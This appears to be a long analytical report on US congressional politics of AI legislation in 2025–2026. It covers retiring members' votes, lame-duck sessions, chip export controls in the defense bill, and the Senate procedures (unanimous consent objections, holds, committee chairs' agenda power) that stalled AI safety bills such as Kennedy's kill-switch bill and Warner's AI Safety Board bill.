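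In January 2026, Speaker Johnson could lose only two Republican votes on a party-line bill, so three of the 36 departing Republicans could have defeated one. But most of them still had reasons to stay loyal. Brookings found that 60 percent of the retiring Republicans were running for another office, compared with a third of the Democrats, and more than half of those Republicans wanted state positions, mostly governorships. By June, Ballotpedia counted only 16 House Republicans who were leaving public office altogether.

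More than 85 percent of the departing House Republicans came from safe Republican districts, according to Roll Call. Members from such districts have had less need to moderate their votes, so they have less reason to vote differently once they decide to leave. On the other hand, Brookings found that the departing Republicans had served five terms on average, compared with 9.9 for the Democrats. Elections have had less time to remove Republicans whose views differ from their voters', although in a safe seat that would have to happen in a primary, and few members lose primaries.

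These findings concern ordinary left-right votes. No one has studied how departing members vote on issues that split both parties, as AI does, so the evidence on AI consists of individual cases.

### Thom Tillis

Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican, announced on June 29, 2025, that he would not seek reelection, after clashing with Trump over the Medicaid cuts in the budget package. Tillis said not running gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit," the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

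Less than two days later, shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, he cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws in the package. OpenAI and Google had argued for the moratorium. Hours later he voted against the package, the president's most important bill.

He may have cast the first of those votes by mistake, according to a person with knowledge of the matter cited by Perrigo and Chow (2025) in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*. Even if he meant it, the vote did not affect the outcome, since the result would otherwise have been 100 to 0. A member who is leaving and whose vote cannot affect the outcome has almost no reason to vote against his own opinion.

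Other departing senators voted the opposite way, to remove the moratorium. They included Mitch McConnell of Kentucky and four Democrats (Dick Durbin, Gary Peters, Jeanne Shaheen and Tina Smith), all of whom had announced their retirements by then. Retiring members also split on the package as a whole. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, announced his retirement on June 30, the day after Tillis, and voted for the final version on July 3.

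Tillis's later comments make it somewhat more plausible that his 2025 vote was deliberate. In September 2026, according to Roll Call, he rejected Trump's "hoax" label but said that the industry should begin with something like the Manhattan Project, working out how to regulate itself and punish companies that broke the rules, and that Congress could then write some of those rules into law. A senator with that view could well have wanted to keep states from regulating AI in 2025.

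He had supported some AI legislation as an original co-sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, a bill to protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized AI copies. His views seem to be those of a pro-business Republican who supports some targeted rules, and there is little sign that retirement changed them.

Tillis disagreed with the administration more openly after announcing that he would leave. In October 2026, he accused officials on X of hiding behind denials over the loss of a military capability that Ukraine relied on, according to Votewiser's *Thom Tillis NC Republican Senator*, which reproduces his posts. He was still this blunt nearly 16 months after his announcement, longer than Romano's pattern would suggest. Romano studied House members, whose two-year terms leave them less time after an announcement.

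Retirement made Tillis easier to persuade on an AI bill in one way, because he had less to fear from compromise than the state legislators whom Anderson and colleagues surveyed about their primary voters. Tillis, whose seat the Democrat Roy Cooper will take in January, told Roll Call in May that he was counting the days he had left to get things done, and complained about colleagues who reject a good bill because it is imperfect. A sponsor would still have needed a bill he liked. Retirement could make it safer for him to vote for industry-led standards that Trump opposed, but it gave him no reason to support strict federal audits.

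### Other departing members with a record on AI

Marsha Blackburn is the best example of a member considering another office. After negotiating and then abandoning a compromise with Ted Cruz, she sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium in July 2025. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, on her Senate office's website, she praised states for protecting people while Congress worked on the issue, and cited Tennessee's law against using AI to copy musicians' voices.

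By March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn was running for governor and had drafted a bill to override state AI rules, which she called a "patchwork" (Konnath, *Senator Unveils Draft AI Bill Intended To Wipe Out State Regs*, 2026). In April, she promoted it as the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*.

This seems to fit the assumption by Jenkins and colleagues that members running for higher office stay close to the party because they need it. Naming a bill after the president is a clear way for a Republican candidate for governor to show loyalty. But Blackburn had not opposed preemption in principle. In July 2025 she said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal protections for children online and for privacy, and her 2026 draft combined preemption with federal protections. Child-safety advocates and groups representing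 musicians supported the draft. Running for governor also gave her a reason to oppose preemption, because a future governor would want to defend the state's powers.

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, stayed close to her party's position after announcing her retirement in December 2025. Ballotpedia's *Fifty-five members of Congress have announced they will not seek re-election* (2026) lists her among the departing senators. Six months before the announcement, she had introduced a bill to shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) reports that she still favored some federal preemption in 2026 but said that senators who agreed on the principle disagreed about how much. Her decision to retire does not seem to have changed her goal or her willingness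 to wait for agreement.

Marjorie Taylor Greene broke with her party on AI before she decided to leave. She came out against the moratorium in June 2025, and after the Senate removed it she wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now," according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). She announced her resignation that November, after Trump had withdrawn his support for her, mostly over other disputes. Counting her among members who opposed their party on AI after deciding to leave would be a mistake, because her habit of dissent came first and probably contributed to her departure.

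Her resignation took effect on January 5, 2026, and the seat stayed empty until Clay Fuller, another Republican, won a special election on April 7. Her departure left Republicans with one fewer vote for three months, but it also removed one of the few House Republicans who had publicly promised to vote against a bill because it overrode state AI laws. If she had instead retired at the end of her term, she could have voted until January 2027 without fearing voters or party leaders.

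## What changes in a lame-duck session

A lame-duck session is any meeting of the old Congress between the November election and January 3, when the new Congress takes over. During those weeks, dozens of departing members can still vote, but they will not face their old voters again and need little from party leaders. Greene gave up that position by resigning. "Lame duck" was a name for bankrupt businessmen in eighteenth-century Britain, and by the 1830s it also covered officeholders whose departure date was known, according to *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research office. The service counts 25 lame-duck sessions from 1935 to 2024.

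### How often Congress holds one and what it passes

Lame-duck sessions used to be occasional. Between 1935 and 1998, only 12 of 32 Congresses held one, often because of a war or a single urgent matter. In 1948, both chambers met on December 31 for less than an hour and a half. In 1954, only the Senate returned, to censure Joseph McCarthy. Since 2000, both chambers have come back after every election, and they have stayed longer. The House met on 8 days after the 2002 election and on 28 days after the 2024 election.

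Most lame-duck work concerns spending and defense. In the sessions from 2000 to 2024, Congress passed 49 regular appropriations acts and 26 stopgap measures to keep agencies running. It also finished the annual defense authorization in seven of the eight sessions from 2010 to 2024.

Congress has also passed laws without a deadline in lame-duck sessions, including the 2010 repeal of the ban on openly gay troops and the 2022 Respect for Marriage Act, which protects same-sex marriage. The marriage bill's Senate sponsors openly postponed the vote until after the midterms because they expected more Republicans to support it then. It passed 61 to 36 with twelve Republican votes, though nobody can know how many Republicans would have voted yes in September.

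### The ship subsidy and the Twentieth Amendment

Until 1933, every Congress ended with a lame-duck session. Members elected in November took office the following March and often did not meet until December, 13 months after the election. The old Congress, including its defeated members, held a full session in the meantime.

In November 1922, two weeks after heavy Republican losses, President Warren Harding called Congress back to pass a subsidy for American merchant ships. Defeated Republicans overwhelmingly supported it, and Harding later gave them a disproportionate share of administration jobs. Albert Lasker, the chairman of the Shipping Board, reportedly kept a list of which Republicans wanted favors and how they voted. The House passed the bill, but a Senate filibuster killed it.

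Senator George Norris, a Nebraska Republican, responded with a constitutional amendment to start each new Congress sooner after the election. The Senate passed it in four successive Congresses, but the two chambers did not agree on a text until 1932. The states ratified it as the Twentieth Amendment, and newspapers predicted the end of lame ducks. The amendment shortened the gap between an election and the new Congress to two months but did not stop the old Congress from meeting during it.

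Norris may have exaggerated the problem. In *Legislative Shirking in the Pre-Twentieth Amendment Era*, Jenkins and Nokken (2008) tested his arguments on the sessions from 1877 to 1933 and found little systematic evidence that exiting members changed their behavior, or that presidents and majority leaders gained the undue influence he feared. The striking case of the ship subsidy does not seem to have been typical.

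### Comparing members who leave with members who stay

Party leaders can do little to a member who will be gone in a few weeks, but a returning member will need a committee post in January. Voters have less influence than usual over both, because a returning House member will not face them again for two years. Jeffery Jenkins and Timothy Nokken used this difference between departing and returning members to test for party pressure, in an article whose abstract appears in *Lame Ducks as a Natural Experiment* (2008), a post on the political scientist's blog Mungowitz End. If departing members drift further from their party than returning members do, the likely reason is that leaders have lost influence over them.

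For example, suppose exiting and returning Republicans both sit 0.10 from their party's median on the ideal-point scale before an election. Afterward, the exiting members sit 0.16 away and the returning members 0.12. The 0.02 shift common to both groups may have occurred because the bills changed after the election. The exiting members' additional 0.04 shift is the estimate of how much closer party pressure had kept them to the median.

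The comparison is imperfect because returning members still expect to face voters, so part of the gap could come from voters rather than leaders. Defeated members also tend to come from competitive districts, and the study of narrow losers described earlier found that such members go back to voting like the rest of their party after they lose.

In the lame-duck sessions from 1877 to 1933, exiting House members moved further from their party's median than returning members did. Leaders also found it harder to apply pressure because so many members were leaving. Jenkins and Nokken found little evidence of shirking in their other article on the same period, but the two findings can both hold if the extra movement was real and small.

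After 1933, the difference between sessions largely disappeared, and leaders could press members and keep bills off the floor about as well after an election as before it. Jenkins and Nokken suggest this is partly because fewer members leave in a typical modern Congress. The 2026 election produced unusually high turnover, so their finding for modern Congresses may apply less well to the lame-duck session after it.

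Nokken (2013), in *Uncertainty and Roll-Call Voting in Lame-Duck Sessions*, studied the 12 Congresses between 1969 and 2010 that held such sessions. Departing members missed more votes and strayed more from their usual positions, which made vote outcomes harder to predict. The resulting changes in roll calls were "subtle but statistically significant." This unpredictability matters more to a speaker with a two-vote margin than to one with a forty-vote margin, even if the average member's behavior hardly changes.

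### How large the changes are

*How Lame Are Lame Ducks?* (2016) gives the clearest effect sizes, based on more than 52,000 House and Senate roll calls between 1939 and 2014. Koopman, Mitchell and Hamilton wrote it for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University.

Congress tends to take up its hardest bills late in the year, whether or not there is an election, so simply comparing December votes with June votes would be misleading. The Mercatus researchers controlled for the month of each vote and the Congress that held it. They could separate the effect of the calendar from that of the election because November and December of odd-numbered years are not lame-duck periods. They also looked separately at sessions held just after a party had lost its majority in the chamber.

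| Measure | Typical level | Change in lame-duck sessions | Change after the majority lost the chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| House members missing a vote | 9% | +4.2 points | +3.4 points |
| Senators missing a vote | 10% | +2.8 points | +3.3 points |
| House majority members voting with their party | about 83%, both parties | −3.2 points | −4.9 points |
| Senate majority members voting with their party | about 80%, both parties | −2.4 points | −2.6 points |

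These changes are small. Even in a lame-duck session, more than 85 percent of House members vote, and about four in five of those side with their party. Koopman and colleagues find this unsurprising because most members have just won reelection.

The 2026 session belongs in the last column for both chambers. If the average held, about 11 more of the 218 House Republicans would defect on a typical vote, enough to defeat any party-line bill, because the party could lose only two or three votes. But the average probably overstates the number, because it covers decades when parties were much less united than they are now. Johnson could also avoid the problem by scheduling bills with some Democratic support. About 15 more House members would miss each vote, but that would change the margin only if more of them came from one party than the other.

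The largest change was in the Senate, where a vote was about 14 percentage points less likely to win support from most members of both parties after a party lost its majority. The losing party may have been pushing its own bills while it could, or the winners may have stopped making deals. The House had no statistically significant change. This measure of bipartisanship is strict, and the Senate's November 2026 vote for faster environmental reviews probably would not meet it, although the vote passed with help from outside the Republican Party.

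The gap between returning and departing members may be larger than these averages on bills that affect one industry. According to research cited by Koopman and colleagues, 57 percent of returning House members supported a protectionist bill in the 1982 lame-duck session, while 66 percent of departing members opposed it. Party may explain part of that gap, because Republicans had just lost 26 House seats and were less inclined to support protection. A separate study found that campaign contributions from the auto industry predicted how returning representatives voted on a 2008 bailout of car manufacturers, but not how retiring representatives voted. AI and chip companies might likewise have less influence over departing members, except those hoping to work for them.

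### Whether a defeated Congress should pass laws

In *The Implications of Regular Lame-Duck Sessions in Congress for Representative Government*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Wallner and Winfree (2016) argue against these sessions. They argue that voters can hold a representative accountable only if the representative will face them again and they can tell who is responsible for a law. Departing members will not face voters again, and returning House members have two years before the next election. The large, hurried bills of December also make responsibility harder to trace.

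Wallner and Winfree also object that congressional leaders now deliberately postpone controversial votes to protect their members. They want Congress to pass its spending and defense bills before the election and, except in emergencies, leave disputed subjects to the new Congress. Wallner and Winfree are conservatives, but Bruce Ackerman, a liberal law professor at Yale, raised a similar objection in 2010, writing that it was "utterly undemocratic for repudiated representatives to legislate."

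Defenders reply that Congress must still finish the work left over in November, such as funding agencies and passing the military's annual authorization. Wallner and Winfree accept that the sessions give Congress a chance to complete its work, but they blame Congress for needing them. Members' terms also run until January 3, so voters in 2024 elected them to serve through these weeks too.

Koopman and colleagues reply to Ackerman that voters have rejected few of the members who vote in these sessions. Since 1962, only 6 percent of representatives and 13 percent of senators had lost reelection. That reply is weaker in 2026, after Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and nine Senate seats. Ackerman's objection is strongest against a bill that the new Congress would reject, such as broad preemption with few federal duties, and much weaker against a bill that both the old and new Congresses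 would pass.

### Why Republicans might hurry and Democrats might wait

Republicans controlled both chambers in November and December 2026 and were about to lose both. Jenkins and Nokken found that in the sessions of 1877 to 1933, majority leaders in this position often let bills pass over the opposition of most of their own party, which political scientists call a roll. Jenkins and Nokken call these cases strategic rolls because the leaders accepted a small loss to avoid a larger one in the next Congress.

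In a lame-duck session, House Republican leaders could in theory accept an AI safety bill that they would normally block. Bills can be rated for strictness from 0, which is existing federal law, to 10. If most House Republicans want a 2, they prefer existing law to a bill at 5. But if they expect the next Congress to enact a 7, they are better off with a 5 in December.

Trump's veto removes most of that motive. If he signs nothing above 3, the new Congress can enact at most a 3 without an override, and most Republicans would prefer that to existing law. So they have no reason to pass a 5 in December, and he would not sign it anyway. Democrats have little reason to accept a 2 in December if they can get a 3 in the spring.

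Republicans have a better reason to hurry on preemption, because they are losing the power to bring their bill to the floor. Until January 3, their leaders control the schedule but need seven Democratic senators to end debate. After that, Democratic leaders can decline to schedule the bill.

Democrats can therefore demand major concessions in exchange for preemption or wait, and if they wait, the state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois remain law. The three-year preemption term in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, described in Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), would outlast Trump's presidency by almost a year if Congress enacted it in December 2026. Waiting is harder for a Democrat who thinks that advanced models are an urgent danger and that state laws are too weak to contain it.

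Time is also short for any bill that Trump opposes. If Congress adjourns for good before the president's ten days to act run out, he can kill a bill by not signing it (a pocket veto). Trump could do this to any bill that reaches him after December 22. Congress needs still more time to override a regular veto. In 2020, Trump vetoed the defense bill on December 23, and the House (322–87) and Senate (81–13) finished overriding the veto on January 1. Trump was about to leave office then, but he will not be in January 2027.

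### Chip export controls in the defense bill

The AI measure that advanced furthest in the session concerned the processors used to train and run models. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and federal export controls limit which of them it can sell to China.

In July 2026, well before the election, the manager's amendment to the Senate defense bill, a package of changes offered together, was already set to include the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website. The bills are meant to keep AI chips and the equipment for making them out of China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three with support from both parties.

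By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two bills for the American Enterprise Institute. In November, the House bill still lacked the Senate bill's chip controls, so supporters needed the negotiators to accept them.

Opponents wanted the negotiators to leave the chip export controls out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued on November 17 that the controls would harm the American chip industry. A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the country needed no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions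 needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He was not necessarily rejecting the Senate measures, which also target newer chips.

Opinion in Congress was moving the other way, with many Republicans joining Democrats in favoring tighter controls (Talking Points Memo, *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*). House and Senate leaders agreed to add the three bills. On December 3, Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). That article, from a Pakistani technology news site, draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

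The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks championed, would bar American companies from selling chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the government lets Nvidia sell there case by case. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the defense package, which both chambers still had to pass and Trump had to sign.

A year earlier, lawmakers had left a milder measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defense bill. It would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). There was no lame-duck session in 2025, which was not an election year, but the 2026 session probably explains the timing of the stronger controls better than the result. Congress usually finishes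 the defense bill in December whether or not there has been an election. The Senate's managers had already planned to include the stronger controls four months before the 2026 election, and Republican opinion of Nvidia had soured.

The chip controls were also easier to pass in these weeks than AI safety and preemption bills are. They had support in both parties, so Democrats had less to gain by waiting for January.

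### Preemption and antitrust

According to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), the window for AI legislation before the midterms was "essentially shut" by mid-September, although a few senators were still trying. Ted Cruz said a committee vote on his own effort would have to wait for the lame duck. The defense bill was the obvious vehicle for anything that could not pass alone.

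Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to use the defense bill to exempt AI companies from antitrust law. Antitrust law prohibits competitors from colluding, so an exemption could let AI developers cooperate, for instance on safety, with less risk of a lawsuit.

By December 3, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three measures, all concerning chips. None would override state AI laws or create an antitrust exemption. Negotiators could still add either provision to the final text, but a preemption clause would be riskier because Congress had left one out a year earlier, and a Democratic negotiator now has more reason to refuse. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act by January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, with Trahan in the majority.

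### Departing members in the session

Neither of the two senators most closely associated with the chip deal was leaving Congress. Scott's term runs until January 2029 and Banks's until January 2031, but Scott was about to lose his committee chairmanship to a Democrat. If he had refused to approve the controls, he might only have delayed them, because the next Congress could pass them without him. That would have made his approval easier to get, though there is no direct evidence that it affected his decision.

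Departing members could have mattered more on a frontier safety bill that Trump was willing to sign. Such a bill would need 13 Republican senators if all 47 Democrats supported it, and at least seven Republicans were leaving the Senate. Bill Cassidy, John Cornyn, Susan Collins and Roger Marshall had lost their reelection bids, and Thom Tillis, Mitch McConnell and Cynthia Lummis were retiring. But Senate leaders had not brought such a bill to the floor by December 5.

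## How one senator or one committee chair can stop an AI bill

In the fall of 2026, a single senator or committee chair, as well as Senate leaders, could stop a frontier safety bill. A senator can refuse unanimous consent, and a committee chair can decline to hold a vote on a bill, however large the majority behind it. These powers don't depend on narrow majorities, so they will outlast those of 2025 and 2026. In the House, by contrast, a discharge petition lets a few members force a vote that their leaders don't want.

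| Power | What it blocks | What it cannot block | How others overcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting to unanimous consent | Passing a bill at once, without a vote | A vote after debate | 60 votes and a week or so of floor time |
| Placing a hold | A leader's attempt to arrange unanimous consent | A vote after debate | The leader calls up the bill anyway |
| Refusing to schedule a bill in committee | A committee vote | A bill that the majority leader takes straight to the floor, or a clause in a must-pass bill | Help from the majority leader or, in the House, a discharge petition |
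| Signing a discharge petition | House leaders' refusal to hold a vote | Inaction in the Senate, or a veto | Leaders talk signers out of it before they reach 218 |

### Unanimous consent and holds

The Senate passes most of its bills by unanimous consent or voice vote because other procedures take so long. Before asking for consent on the floor, party leaders usually message every senator's office to find out whether anyone objects. A senator who objects can privately tell their party's leader, which is called a hold. Although Senate rules don't give senators a right to hold a bill, holds work because the leader expects the senator to object on the floor and so usually doesn't ask for consent.

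Even a small chance of objection from each senator can make unanimous consent unlikely. If each of the 99 senators other than the sponsor has an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, a bill passes with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 percent. If each has a 2 percent chance, the probability falls to about 14 percent. Unanimous consent therefore suits bills that almost no senator opposes. The Senate used it in February 2025 to pass the Take It Down Act, Ted Cruz's bill against publishing sexually explicit images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI.

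Nobody knows how many holds senators place, because most leave no public record. For *The Politics of Obstruction* (2015), Nicholas Howard and Jason Roberts had to rely on party leaders' records that cover only Republican holds over a limited period. In January 2011, the Senate voted 92 to 4 to require senators to publish their names within two working days after someone objects on their behalf. The requirement applies only after an objection on the floor, so a hold that deters a leader from asking for unanimous consent can stay secret.

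Passing a bill despite an objection can take the majority leader more than a week. Sixteen senators sign a motion to end debate, and the Senate votes on the motion two days later. If 60 senators agree, up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. A determined opponent can make the leader do this twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. If the leader files the first motion on a Monday, the Senate votes on it on Wednesday and takes up the bill on Thursday, when the leader files the second motion. The Senate votes on that motion the following Monday and passes the bill on Tuesday or Wednesday.

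Senators filed more than 300 cloture motions in the 2021–2022 Congress, most of them on nominations. The Senate has only a few dozen working weeks a year, so the majority leader must decide whether an AI bill is worth one of those weeks. An objection matters less if the leader cares a lot about the bill, and more late in a Congress, when few weeks are left.

Few senators have delayed as much by withholding consent as Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican. For most of 2023, he refused to let the Senate approve senior military promotions in routine batches, in protest at a Pentagon policy on travel for abortions. The Senate could have voted on each officer separately, and did so for a few of the most senior, but by the end more than 400 promotions were waiting, far too many for individual votes. He dropped most of his objections that December without winning a change in the policy. A senator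 blocking one AI bill has less leverage, because the majority leader needs to find floor time for only one bill.

### Rand Paul and the kill switch

On September 16, 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The company, not the government, would decide when to shut the model down. Under the rival House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the government could also order a shutdown after a serious incident, according to Lieu's office.

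Kennedy argued that people must be able to turn off a system they can no longer control. He warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could at worst produce a model beyond effective human control, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyze drug prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy turned it down because another study could mean more delay.

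The next day, Paul told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted Congress to first hear from people in the industry and debate the regulatory structure.

A sponsor can address Paul's worry about doctors by redrafting the bill to cover only developers above a threshold of computing power and spending, as the FRONTIER Act does. His complaint about haste is harder to answer on the floor, because passing a bill by unanimous consent skips the debate he was asking for. Kennedy's position was weaker on procedure than on substance, but accepting Paul's offer of a study committee would almost certainly have delayed legislation until 2027, because a committee formed in late September would have had about three months before the Congress ended.

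Paul had only stopped the Senate from passing the bill that evening, although *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) reported that he had killed it. Kennedy could ask again, or persuade Majority Leader John Thune to give the bill floor time, in which case Paul would have one vote out of 100.

Kennedy probably could not have found the 60 votes he would then have needed. He told Fox News that his fellow Republicans had "no appetite" for acting on AI. Before the attempt, he had told Everett and Gold that he wasn't sure whether anyone would object, but that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. If he was right about his colleagues, other Republicans might well have objected if Paul had stayed away. Paul was pivotal, in the sense of changing the outcome, only if nobody else would have objected.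 Because one objection is enough, any other opponents could stay silent while Paul took the blame.

### Ted Cruz's two objections

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried next with a much stricter bill. He had planned to make his request on September 24, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, but made it on September 29. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to:

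- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it
- put safety plans in place
- report any safety or security incident within 30 days, and within 72 hours if it puts national security in imminent danger

Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible" and said no member of either party he had spoken to thought Congress could do nothing. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, argued that companies heading for enormous stock market listings could not be trusted to put safety ahead of shareholder profit, Roll Call reported. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed to safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks.

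Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He said that federal standards also had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, which Warner's bill did not do to his satisfaction. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He also objected to the procedure, saying that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner."

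The procedural complaint had some merit. The bill did not yet have a number when Warner asked the Senate to pass it, so no committee could have held a hearing on that text. Few senators would normally let a bill create a new regulator without amendments or a recorded vote. But Cruz chaired the committee that oversees the Commerce Department and could have offered Warner a hearing. Instead, he said he was still working on his own bill on catastrophic risks.

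Warner probably expected an objection. A request that is bound to fail can still be useful because, unlike a private hold, it makes an opponent object in public and explain why. It also takes the sponsor little effort. On October 1, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. The Senate had already passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

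Cruz objected again on September 30, this time to a Republican's bill. Marsha Blackburn asked for unanimous consent to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would let people sue over unauthorized AI copies of their voice or likeness. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee that summer, but on the floor he said it was not ready because it might restrict satire or AI-generated images like those President Trump shares online. Blackburn replied that it did not threaten free speech and was aimed partly at scams. Senators had already held hearings and taken technical advice on the bill. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) quotes Chris Coons of Delaware, a Democratic co-sponsor, who called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

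This is the clearest of the three cases because NO FAKES had gone through the usual steps, so Cruz's objection rested on its content and on his wider disagreement with Blackburn over AI legislation. A committee vote for a bill is weak evidence that a senator will let it pass unamended, because senators often vote a bill out of committee on the understanding that its sponsors will keep working on it. Cruz told Blackburn that he was happy to work with her but said, "at least as of now, I object."

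In two weeks, two senators blocked three AI bills without a recorded vote. Each bill needed floor time that Thune had not offered, and the Senate was about to leave for the elections. Objections in March would have left sponsors several months to negotiate changes or ask for a week on the floor, but these came in late September, leaving only a lame-duck session already crowded with spending and defense bills.

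Retirement and party discipline explain little about these objections. Neither Paul nor Cruz was leaving the Senate. Paul often votes alone, and he objected to a bill from his own party. Cruz's objection to Warner's bill matched the president's opposition to AI regulation, but Cruz had made the same arguments about state laws since 2025.

### What a committee chair can refuse to do

A committee chair can stop a bill less visibly than a senator who objects on the floor. The chair leaves the bill off the agenda for a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

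If a committee chair won't take up a bill, Senate rules let three members of the committee request a special meeting on it. If the chair still doesn't call one, a majority of the committee can. This seldom helps the minority party, because members of the majority party would have to defy their own chair, who controls what happens to their bills for the rest of the Congress.

The majority leader can bypass a committee chair who blocks a bill. Senators can have a new bill placed directly on the Senate's calendar without sending it to committee, and the leader can call it up from there. Negotiators can also put a clause into a must-pass bill, though they normally ask the chair responsible for the subject to approve it, which is why Tim Scott's approval mattered for the chip export controls in the December defense bill. A chair therefore has less power to stop a bill the more the majority leader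 wants to pass it.

Even a bill the committee chair supports can stall after leaving committee, because only the majority leader can call it up for a floor vote. On April 30, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which is meant to protect children from AI chatbots, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). Its sponsors included Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Days later, the Senate had not scheduled a vote, according to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026).

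### The talks among Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune

Nobody had introduced the Senate's most promising AI safety bill of 2026, which Cruz was negotiating with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. An earlier bill by Thune and Klobuchar on AI innovation and accountability had passed the Commerce Committee in the previous Congress.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes draft terms that Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

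These terms were stricter than Cruz's floor speeches might suggest. A power to block a release goes beyond the FRONTIER Act's published safety plans and incident reports. The Republican side was considering a federal veto over new models in a bill that would displace state laws, which shows how much it valued preemption. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

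The talks slowed down over about two months:

- Before the August recess, Cruz canceled a markup on AI, saying that he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.
- In early September, he said that the committee might hold a markup that month.
- On September 9, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, made her concerns about the bill public.
- On September 15, neither Thune nor Cruz was sure that the bill could advance.
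- On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election.

Cantwell had given the negotiators feedback in the past but was not one of them. In a floor speech on September 15, she called for strong federal standards with "independent testing and real safeguards," and she opposed overriding state laws in exchange for a weak standard. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) wrote that the dispute was over how far the law should go, but still considered the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year.

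Cantwell could not stop a markup, because Republicans had a majority on the committee. Her opposition mattered on the floor, where a bill needed at least seven Democratic votes, and more if some Republicans defected, as Paul probably would have. Democrats who know little about a technical subject tend to look to their party's senior member on the committee. Klobuchar could bring her own vote and perhaps several others, but a deal that Cantwell publicly called too weak would have been hard to sell to other Democrats.

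Cruz blamed the standstill on a lack of agreement, telling Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." He added that the delay frustrated him. A chair has an interest in blaming a delay on the other party, but Klobuchar, who had no reason to protect Cruz, confirmed that the talks had stalled.

He caused some of the delay. He canceled the summer markup when the Senate still had weeks of work left, and he made preemption a condition, knowing many Democrats would resist it. He could have held a markup without a deal and let members vote on the disputed points one by one. Committees settle many disagreements that way, and a roll call on who should run the tests would at least have shown where members stood.

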